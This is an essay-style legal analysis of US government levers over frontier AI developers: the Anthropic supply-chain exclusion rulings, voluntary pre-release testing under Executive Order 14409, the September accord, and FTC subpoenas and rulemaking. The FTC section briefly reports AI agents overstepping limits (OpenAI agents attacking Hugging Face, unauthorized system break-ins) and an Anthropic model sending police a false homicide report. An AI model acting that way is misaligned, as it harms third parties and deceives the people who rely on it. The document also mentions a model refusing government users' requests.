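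In April 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, without deciding whether it was lawful. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but saw it as mainly financial. They gave great weight to the fact that a suspension would have forced the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a major armed conflict. The judges noted that Anthropic supplies regular updates containing its own safeguards, and that its relationship with the Pentagon had broken down. They were unwilling to manage how, and through whom, the military gets its AI.

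### The September ruling

On 25 September the same judges upheld the exclusion 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit's main opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Rao, and Judge Henderson dissented. The majority disagreed with Lin about the facts and also applied a different statute, as summaries by Mondaq (*D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026) and MeriTalk (*DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*) show.

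| Issue | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary who acts covertly | Any person, even without bad intent |
| Less intrusive measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon showed that none would do |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Prompt notice afterwards satisfied due process, and the skipped statutory steps were harmless |
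| Reason for the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The main question depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas held that training a model not to perform certain tasks manipulates its design, whatever the developer's motive. He pointed out that Claude had refused requests from government users, and he feared that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". According to Lin, the refusals involved a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic's two remaining limits on the Pentagon's use were only contract terms, which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

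Henderson thought Congress had aimed the 2018 Act at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds limits into its product. Her reading fits the statute's wording better, since "otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority's reading is also very broad. Every supplier decides what its product won't do, so under that reading a drone maker that programs its drones to avoid airports would be manipulating them. In the majority's favor, "any person" is plainly wider than "adversary", and the same list includes "extract data" without specifying a motive.

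The court's approach to ambiguity may matter more for future AI rules than its definition of this word. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether the Secretary's determination was reasonable and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. An agency with a security statute might therefore regain some of the deference that agencies lost in *Loper Bright*. That would help most where the statute already covers the kind of action the agency wants to take, as section 4713 covers exclusions.

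### Where the cases stand

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but it may not enforce the wider ban.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court has apparently not ruled on it. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the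 executive since 2018.

In California, Lin's permanent injunction remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported no further action in the California case after the September ruling. The government had appealed her preliminary injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Mondaq advises that the exclusion requires a defence contractor to remove Claude, or certify that it doesn't use it, only when a Pentagon contracting officer gives a specific written direction.

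### Evaluations and reports as contract terms

Suppose a federal agency's contracts for AI services required the developer to report how much compute it used to train the model, hand over its test results for dangerous capabilities, and give government testers 30 days with the model before officials start using it. These terms would probably survive a legal challenge because they concern the product the agency is buying, and a developer that refuses them loses only the sale.

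The agency would have more trouble justifying a demand for the same information about every model the developer trains. It could argue that a supplier's other projects affect its security, which is plausible for a theft of model weights but less so for an unrelated research model. If the agency also required the developer to get its approval before selling any model to the public, the contract would contain a licensing requirement. If it told all its contractors to stop dealing with developers that hadn't agreed, it would be repeating Hegseth's February announcement, for which the government could find no statute.

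Lin made a similar distinction in her First Amendment ruling. The government has more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer, for example by ending a contract, than when it acts as a regulator. She held that the government acted as a regulator when it barred Anthropic from every agency and told private companies not to deal with Anthropic.

Unfortunately for officials, most of their leverage lies on the regulatory side of that line, because a developer with large private sales can afford to lose a government contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

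An agency might use section 4713 to support its testing rules. If a developer refused all outside tests, officials could say they had no way to know whether a hacker had tampered with the model. That risk is closer to what Congress had in mind in 2018 than the dispute with Anthropic was. A developer that offered to let the agency test its model would have a strong argument against exclusion, because testing is less intrusive.

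The September ruling also gives agencies a way to discourage AI safeguards. If safety training counts as manipulation, a developer could lose government work for teaching its model to refuse dangerous requests. A Secretary could use the same purchasing power to push for stricter safeguards or for none.

Contract terms would miss any developer that doesn't sell to the government, however capable its models are, and any model that a company uses only internally, unless the contract covered it. If an agency downloads a model with openly published weights, or pays a cloud company to run it, the original developer may never sign a contract, and the cloud company may know little about how the model was trained. Bills that would require reports from Pentagon suppliers have the same gap. A supplier can also stop selling to the government. Anthropic kept selling Claude to the public throughout its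 dispute with the Pentagon, and the government took two of its models off the market only in June, with an export order.

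## Voluntary testing before release: whether it amounts to a licence

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order, lets AI developers submit new models for government testing before release but doesn't require them to. Critics on the left and the right say this is in effect a licensing system. They have a good case about the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but later events are harder to judge, partly because the White House has kept the details of the testing scheme secret.

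### What the order provides

In section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up two things.

One is a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers, but a company can't look up the threshold. Training compute is not a factor. As the order is worded, a model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

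The other is a voluntary framework that the agencies were to design with AI developers. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", although press reports often described them as a review before public release. A developer that hands over a model on 1 March could give it to its partners on 31 March, but the order sets no date for giving everyone else access. Heath, in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, points out that the government and a willing developer could limit access to those partners indefinitely.

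Under the final clause of section 3, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but an agency can still use a licensing power it has under another law. The Commerce Department didn't violate the clause when it used export controls ten days later, although few developers can have expected this after reading the order.

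Trump named no statute as the source of his authority, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America". The order does cite a statute that defines national security systems, and it tells prosecutors to enforce criminal laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. None of these statutes lets an official demand access to a model. Heath argues that a compulsory version without a statute behind it would quickly fail in court, and the major questions cases support his view. A President doesn't need a statute for the voluntary version, which lets agencies accept what companies offer them.

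### OpenAI's staged release

The government was already testing models by agreement. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre had also renegotiated earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

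In late June, while the new framework was still unfinished, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which identified the offices, reported that the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

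OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say officials had over which companies were included. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies' participation, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names with the government. If officials could remove a company from the list, they were deciding who could use the product.

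OpenAI made clear that it would have preferred an open launch. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the preview as a short-term step towards broader availability and said that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" in an online post.

The testing centre then examined the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. OpenAI released the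 model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### A framework that companies had to memorise

Officials circulated a draft of the framework, and companies sent back changes. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete and briefed invited companies the next day, but it did not plan to publish the document. Nobody at the briefing could scan or photograph the final text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reports that the companies have therefore been relying essentially on memory.

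Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

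The definition of a covered model was still vague in September. One source summarised it for Axios as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean".

A developer that hasn't been briefed can't sensibly volunteer for a process whose terms it hasn't seen, and Semafor reported industry concern that such firms might stay out for that reason. Keeping the tests themselves secret is easier to defend, because developers could train their models to a published hacking benchmark. But officials could publish the threshold for review and keep the tests classified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the example of encryption, where export rules published key lengths for decades while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret.

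### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a second voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to enter computer systems without authorization. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members should receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems.

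These are a kind of model evaluation, but the company hires the examiner and the results go to its own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Consumer protection law would determine whether a company that broke its pledge was deceiving customers. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the steps into law.

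The accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee

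Nobody set a date for the auditors to finish, so a company that signed a contract on 30 December for an audit due in 2028 would have met the deadline.

Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment used to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic's executives now discuss their voluntary commitments with him while the company fights that designation in court.

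### The charge of licensing in practice

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that voluntary testing amounts to a licence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime. But soon after pulling the models of an OpenAI competitor off the market, officials asked for changes, decided who got early access and influenced the date of a public release. He argues that OpenAI must have noticed the connection. By October he was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), which models the framework covers and who may read it.

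People with very different politics agree with him. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the process "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than formal licensing. An agency like the Food and Drug Administration has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and allow appeals, while a developer that officials persuade to wait gets neither reasons nor an appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that the administration doesn't seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it.

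Heath objects instead that the leading developers may like the arrangement, because a company that helps to write the rules and choose the trusted partners can protect its position against smaller rivals. If he is right, "licence" is a slightly inaccurate word for the problem, since the companies under review would share the government's power rather than submit to it.

The administration replies that companies remain free to decline, and there is decent evidence that they want some testing. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), laboratories said they were eager to get defensive tools to the people who protect computer networks. According to Heath, an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company wanted mandatory evaluations so that no single laboratory would make such decisions alone. Government testers also have classified knowledge about foreign hackers that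 private developers lack.

The same Axios report mentions another motive, avoiding "more draconian steps". A company can sincerely want a government test and also be afraid to refuse one, so its public support for testing doesn't settle whether it felt free to launch on its planned date.

### What happened to the companies

An evaluation works as a licence if the developer must wait for a pass before releasing its model. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it did, and it changed its product during the talks and opened the model to the public after officials had dropped their objections. During that 13-day wait, the evaluation had nearly the same practical effect as a licence.

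Anthropic's experience does not clearly show what happens to a company that refuses testing, though it is often cited as proof. The company had let government testers examine Fable before the launch, and that gave it no protection. According to David Sacks, it refused a demand after release to fix or withdraw the model over a specific alleged danger. No public case shows whether officials would have treated a company that only declined testing more leniently or more harshly.

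Events since July give the critics less support. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the White House meeting in September without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, and there is no report of the government punishing either company for it. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* describes how Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model first to trusted cybersecurity partners under its own programme, apparently without a government request. Developers sometimes stage a release because they think it prudent. The process also doesn't keep every dangerous model off the market, since by early September OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's own highest level of cybersecurity risk.

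Officials exercised something like a licensing power over one release in June and July 2026, and could probably do so again with any developer that believes the June export order might be repeated. It is too early to call this a settled regime. OpenAI's approval, if it was one, also differed from a licence in that it gave the company no legal protection, whereas an agency normally needs a reason to revoke a licence.

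### Why there is little to challenge in court

To challenge the process under the Administrative Procedure Act, a developer would first need a final agency action. The Supreme Court explained in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that a final action must complete the agency's decision-making and either determine rights or obligations or have other legal consequences.

A request to delay a launch fails the second half of that test, because the developer breaks no law by ignoring it. The NSA's designation of a covered frontier model is a formal decision, but it would probably fail too, because its only known effect is to make the model eligible for a voluntary programme. The order itself isn't reviewable under the Act because the President isn't an agency, and White House staff who only advise him may not count as one either.

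The framework isn't a published rule either, so a developer would have trouble arguing that the agencies skipped public comment. Courts sometimes treat informal guidance as a binding rule when officials enforce it as one, as Judge Gilliam did with the $100,000 H-1B charge. But the agencies in that case demanded payment and rejected petitions that came without it. To use the same argument, a developer would need evidence that officials penalise companies that stay outside the framework.

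A developer would also have to be willing to sue. OpenAI lost 13 days, and suing would have angered the officials it was negotiating with. The model would have been on sale before a judge considered the case. Courts can hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for review, but the developer would still have to bring the case.

A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June might have been more willing to sue, as Legion LegalTech was when it lost Fable. But Legion could point to a written government order, while OpenAI's customer would have had to prove that the government, rather than OpenAI's own judgment, caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users and two states alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to take down posts. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that they lacked standing, largely because the platforms had their own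 reasons for removing such material. OpenAI likewise has its own safety policies, and the White House insists that the company made the decision to delay the release.

### When a request becomes a threat

The First Amendment restricts officials who use pressure to get what they couldn't legally order, but that restriction protects speech.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a commission that Rhode Island had created to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission had no power to ban a book. It sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued.

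The state argued that it had only given advice, which distributors could ignore. The Supreme Court looked at how the system worked in practice and found that the distributor had not complied voluntarily. It observed that people don't lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The publishers won even though the commission had never written to them.

The Supreme Court applied the principle more recently in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, told the insurer Lloyd's in 2018 that her department would be less interested in pursuing certain violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not use the threat of enforcement to punish or suppress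 its views. It made no difference that Vullo had the power to penalise Lloyd's for the violations.

A plaintiff has to show conduct that, in context, people could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts often consider four factors, and none is decisive by itself. If OpenAI had sued over GPT-5.6, the public evidence would have looked like this:

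| Factor | Evidence of a threat | Evidence against one |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' words and tone | Their private messages might show pressure | The White House calls all testing voluntary, and Altman called the talks collaborative |
| Power over the company | Lutnick, who took part in the talks, runs the department that issues export licences | The two offices that made the request can't license or fine anyone |
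| How the company understood it | Altman called the limited launch "bad news" | OpenAI also described it as the best path to a wide release |
| Mention of consequences | Lutnick had cut off Anthropic's models 13 days before the request became public | No report describes an explicit threat to OpenAI |

The threat alone makes a respectable case. The justices in *Bantam Books* cared about context, and an executive who had just watched a rival lose its two newest products would understand the danger without being told.

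### The missing speech

It is harder to show that the officials were aiming at speech. They wanted to delay a product that could find and exploit software flaws, and a court might treat this like asking a company to hold back a faulty lock-picking device. If the request wasn't directed at speech, *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* don't apply, even if the company felt threatened.

A developer could argue that a model's weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) considers that unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but people rarely communicate by reading weights. The argument would be stronger for a company that wanted to publish its weights for researchers than for one selling access to a chatbot, but the framework reportedly does not apply to open models.

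A model's answers look more like speech. If officials had told OpenAI to make GPT-5.6 kinder to the President or less willing to discuss abortion, the company could have argued that the government was suppressing particular views, and the secrecy of the process would have looked much worse. Conner worries about such instructions, given the administration's earlier order against "woke AI". The government can far more easily defend a request to block working attack code.

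Proof is another obstacle, because the important conversations took place in private and a company that sues has to contradict its own friendly public statements. A developer that thinks it is under pressure would benefit from recording who asked for what and what they said would happen if it refused. Even a company that won would probably get only an injunction and no damages, because the Supreme Court has refused to let people sue federal officials personally for First Amendment retaliation.

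Retaliation may still be the most useful claim. Suppose a developer publicly attacks the framework, refuses to hand over its model, and receives an export letter the following week. It could base its claim on its criticism of the government, which is plainly speech, without having to prove that releasing a model is speech. Judge Lin accepted a retaliation claim in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, and a company could bring one over an export letter too. The government would answer that it sent the letter because the model was dangerous, and a developer that had refused every outside test would have little evidence to rebut that.

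## Consumer protection law: what the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 against most US businesses, whatever they sell. An AI developer must obey the Act even if it declines voluntary testing, refuses government contracts and sells only to Americans. The FTC is therefore a good test of how far an agency can go under a very general statute.

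The FTC could very probably require developers to disclose their training compute, and it might get a single company to accept compulsory evaluations in a settlement. A rule requiring evaluations from every developer would be slow to write and easy to challenge in court, and a licensing rule would almost certainly fail.

### Unfairness, deception and reports

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is material to a consumer's decision and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably.

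A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. Under a definition that Congress added in 1994, the FTC has to show that the practice:

- causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to
- causes injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid
- does not have benefits to consumers or competition that outweigh the injury

The FTC may treat public policy as evidence, but not as its main reason for calling something unfair.

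Unfairness law works much better for ordinary harms than for rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer skips a cheap security check, and its travel-booking agent leaks thousands of customers' passport numbers. The injury is substantial, the customers couldn't have prevented it, and skipping the check had almost no benefit. If a developer instead releases a model that might help a terrorist make a virus, the possible harm is far greater, but the FTC would have to show that the release was likely to cause it, and then weigh that harm against the model's value to millions of users.

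Section 6(b) lets the FTC order companies to file "annual or special" reports, or to answer specific questions in writing, about their business, conduct and practices. It can do this without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC has already sent such orders to AI companies. In January 2024 it ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to supply information about their investments and partnerships (O'Brien, 2024). In September 2025 it asked seven chatbot companies how they measure, test and monitor harms to children and teenagers (FTC, 2025).

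### The 2026 investigation

The FTC announced its investigation of AI developers on 30 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Six companies had signed the White House accord the day before. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls the investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. Several incidents had come to light since July, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) mentions another, in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

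On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It sent similar demands to people at other AI companies but did not identify them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

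These subpoenas are "civil investigative demands", which the FTC issues under section 20 of the Act, not section 6(b). The FTC can use them to seek documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone who may have information about a possible violation, and it must describe the conduct it is investigating. It can therefore question METR, a research group that both companies used to examine their incidents, without accusing METR of anything. If a recipient refuses, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the demand.

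The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they did. By early November, the agency had not accused either company of a violation or set a date for the testimony, according to Infobae.

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the administration's AI task force, which in October told the whole industry to report safety incidents immediately. Curi cites no statute for that instruction. If a company ignored it, section 6(b) would be one of the better ways to make reporting a legal duty.

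### Compute reports under section 6(b)

The FTC could easily justify demanding a one-off report on training compute, because how much computing power a developer buys and how it uses that power are plainly part of its business. The FTC already asked about competition for "AI inputs and resources" in its 2024 orders, and computing power is one of the most important of these.

The FTC would still need a reason connected to its own work. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order for special reports under a lenient test. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand can't be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The FTC could justify an order as a way to learn whether a few companies control the chips that their competitors need, or whether developers' safety testing keeps up with the size of their models. It would have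 more trouble justifying questions about whether the Pentagon can rely on a model in a weapon, which suit the Commerce Department's defence surveys better.

The statute's text also supports repeated reports, because it includes the word "annual". The FTC has long made the largest cigarette companies report their sales and advertising every year. For several decades it also collected quarterly financial reports from manufacturers, until the Census Bureau took over in the early 1980s. A developer could argue that quarterly compute reports are neither annual nor special, but the FTC could probably avoid this problem by sending a new special order each quarter.

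The procedure is fairly quick. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) describes orders the FTC sent to nine companies in October 2026 about their use of personal data to set prices and pay. The companies have 45 days to answer, must discuss the order with FTC staff within the first 14 days, and can petition the agency to narrow or withdraw it.

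The number nine probably reflects the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which an agency generally needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more companies. This is a small obstacle for compute reporting, since the FTC could cover most American frontier AI developers with fewer than ten orders.

A section 6(b) order has an advantage over a defence survey because its legal basis doesn't expire. The major questions doctrine is a weak objection to either, because Congress expressly provided for reports.

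Section 6(b) is much less useful for requiring evaluations. In 2025 the FTC asked what steps, "if any", chatbot companies had taken to evaluate safety. A company that had never tested its chatbot could truthfully say so. As with the defence surveys, a power to collect reports doesn't easily extend to ordering new tests.

### What a settlement could require of one company

The FTC could impose an evaluation requirement on a developer by accusing it of unfair or deceptive conduct and negotiating a settlement. The company usually accepts an order, which often lasts 20 years, without admitting that it broke the law. Many data security orders require a company to run a security programme and pay an outside assessor to check it every two years.

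The closest precedent for AI is the FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using such systems for security. Before it later uses any automated biometric system covered by the order, it has to assess the risks and test the system.

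An order against an AI developer could similarly require the company to test each new agent for unauthorized break-ins, hire an assessor and send the results to the FTC. It might also forbid the company to release an agent until it passes, which would be a licensing requirement for one company. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Curi.

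The order matters because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. Once a company is under an order, each violation can cost it more than $50,000, and violations can add up quickly when a product has millions of users.

A developer that refuses to settle has a reasonable chance of avoiding the broadest terms. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required the company to make its data security reasonable without specifying how. An order to make a model "safe" would have the same defect. The FTC could avoid this problem by ordering specific tests, but it would have to connect them to the violation it had proved, so it couldn't easily use a misleading privacy policy to justify requiring tests for biological weapons risks.

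The FTC also has to prove a violation. Some of the 2026 incidents mainly harmed websites or government agencies, and the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers. Ferguson has supported the theory by arguing that developers should answer for the harm their systems do. According to Infobae, he said that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. But that doesn't prove consumers were injured, so deception may be the easier claim.

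### When a broken safety pledge is deception

Companies don't have to promise the public that their models are safe, but a company that does can be liable if the promise misleads people. The FTC already uses section 5 this way for privacy. American companies can choose whether to join a framework for moving personal data from Europe, and the FTC has sued companies that falsely claimed to follow the framework's rules.

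The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favours light regulation, points out that liability ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise. A specific claim about current testing is therefore much riskier for a developer than a general statement of values.

| What the company tells customers | What it does | Is it probably deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
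| It tests every model for hacking ability before release | It releases a model without that test | Yes, because the statement is false |
| It will hire an outside auditor by 31 December | It never plans to, but advertises the promise | Yes, because it misleads customers about its intentions |
| It will hire an outside auditor by 31 December | It tries, fails and announces the delay | Probably not |
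| Safety is at the centre of its work | It cuts its safety budget | Probably not, because the claim is too vague |

The FTC would also have to show that the pledge mattered to customers. It normally presumes this when a company makes an express claim in its advertising. The presumption is harder to apply to a technical policy that few customers have read, or to a promise made to the President at a White House ceremony. The FTC has a much better case if the company repeats that promise on its sales page. For example, a bank choosing an AI agent might well care whether an outsider has audited it.

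The September accord could therefore have some legal effect even though it contains no penalties. But the FTC can only hold a company to what it told people. A company that announces it is dropping a pledge no longer misleads new customers by abandoning it. It can also promise less in the first place. Enforcing pledges could make developers' public commitments more honest but less ambitious.

### A rule for every developer

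The FTC would need a rule to require evaluations from all developers. Congress made such rules difficult to issue in 1975, when it created a special procedure for rules on unfair or deceptive practices. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the Washington Post accused the FTC of becoming a "great national nanny", and Congress then cut back the agency's powers.

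Under the current procedure, the FTC first publishes an advance notice and sends it to committees of Congress. It can propose a rule only if it has reason to believe the targeted practice is prevalent. It must then offer an informal hearing, where interested parties may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. A court can later strike down the rule if substantial evidence doesn't support it. A rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took more than two years, even though hardly anyone opposed it.

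Courts can strike down a rule over a mistake in this procedure. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down the FTC's "click to cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions easier to end, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis. The Act requires that analysis when a rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and a rule on frontier models would almost certainly have a larger effect than that.

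The FTC tried a faster route for its ban on non-compete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a competitor. In April 2024 it adopted the ban, which would have covered about 30 million workers, as a rule on unfair methods of competition. It relied on section 6(g), a short clause that lets it make rules to carry out the Act. In *Ryan LLC v. FTC* (2024), a federal judge in Texas held that section 6(g) allows only procedural rules, not rules that impose new legal duties on employers. She also found the ban unreasonably broad and set it aside nationwide two weeks before it was due to take effect.

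The FTC appealed but later dropped the appeal. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, cites the September 2025 statement in which Ferguson and another commissioner explained why the agency was accepting the court's decision to set aside the rule. The FTC can still sue individual employers over particular non-compete clauses.

*Ryan* doesn't directly block a rule on AI evaluations, because the FTC could instead use the 1975 procedure, which lets it define unfair practices and add requirements meant to prevent them. The FTC could try to show that developers commonly sell agents without checking whether the agents break into other people's systems, that this injures consumers, and that a specified test would reduce the danger. A rule this narrow might survive in court, but one requiring every frontier developer to test for every serious danger would be far more vulnerable, because the FTC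 would have to prove likely consumer injury from each danger and would probably also face a major questions challenge.

A licensing rule is much harder to justify than a reporting rule. Section 5 forbids unfair conduct, but a licensing rule would also stop a careful developer that had injured nobody. The FTC could try to declare every unlicensed release unfair, but releasing a model without a licence doesn't in itself injure consumers. Since the FTC also has no history of approving products before sale, a court would very likely find that Congress had not given it this power.

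### Do major questions limit lawsuits too?

The FTC might try to avoid these problems by suing developers one at a time. If it persuaded a court that releasing a model without certain tests was unfair, other developers would have a strong reason to run those tests.

Louis Capozzi, the Solicitor General of Missouri, argues in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the major questions doctrine should stop agencies from stretching old statutes through lawsuits, which they can do as easily as through rules. A lawsuit may be less fair than a rule, because the public cannot comment and the defendant can be liable for things it did before the agency announced its new interpretation. His main example is cryptocurrency. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in 2021 that only Congress could really address crypto exchanges, and the SEC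 later sued crypto companies under laws from the 1930s.

Capozzi is answering a 2024 article by Todd Phillips and Beau Baumann, who would apply the doctrine only to rules. They argue that an agency bringing a lawsuit makes no law but asks a court to apply an existing statute to one defendant, so the stakes are smaller and a judge supervises the case from the start. They also point out that private parties can sue under some of the same statutes, and that in those suits it would be odd to ask whether Congress had clearly authorized an agency that isn't in the case.

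An Idaho court agreed in *FTC v. Kochava* (2023), a case about a company that sold people's location data. It found the doctrine irrelevant because the FTC was "merely asking a court to interpret and apply a statute".

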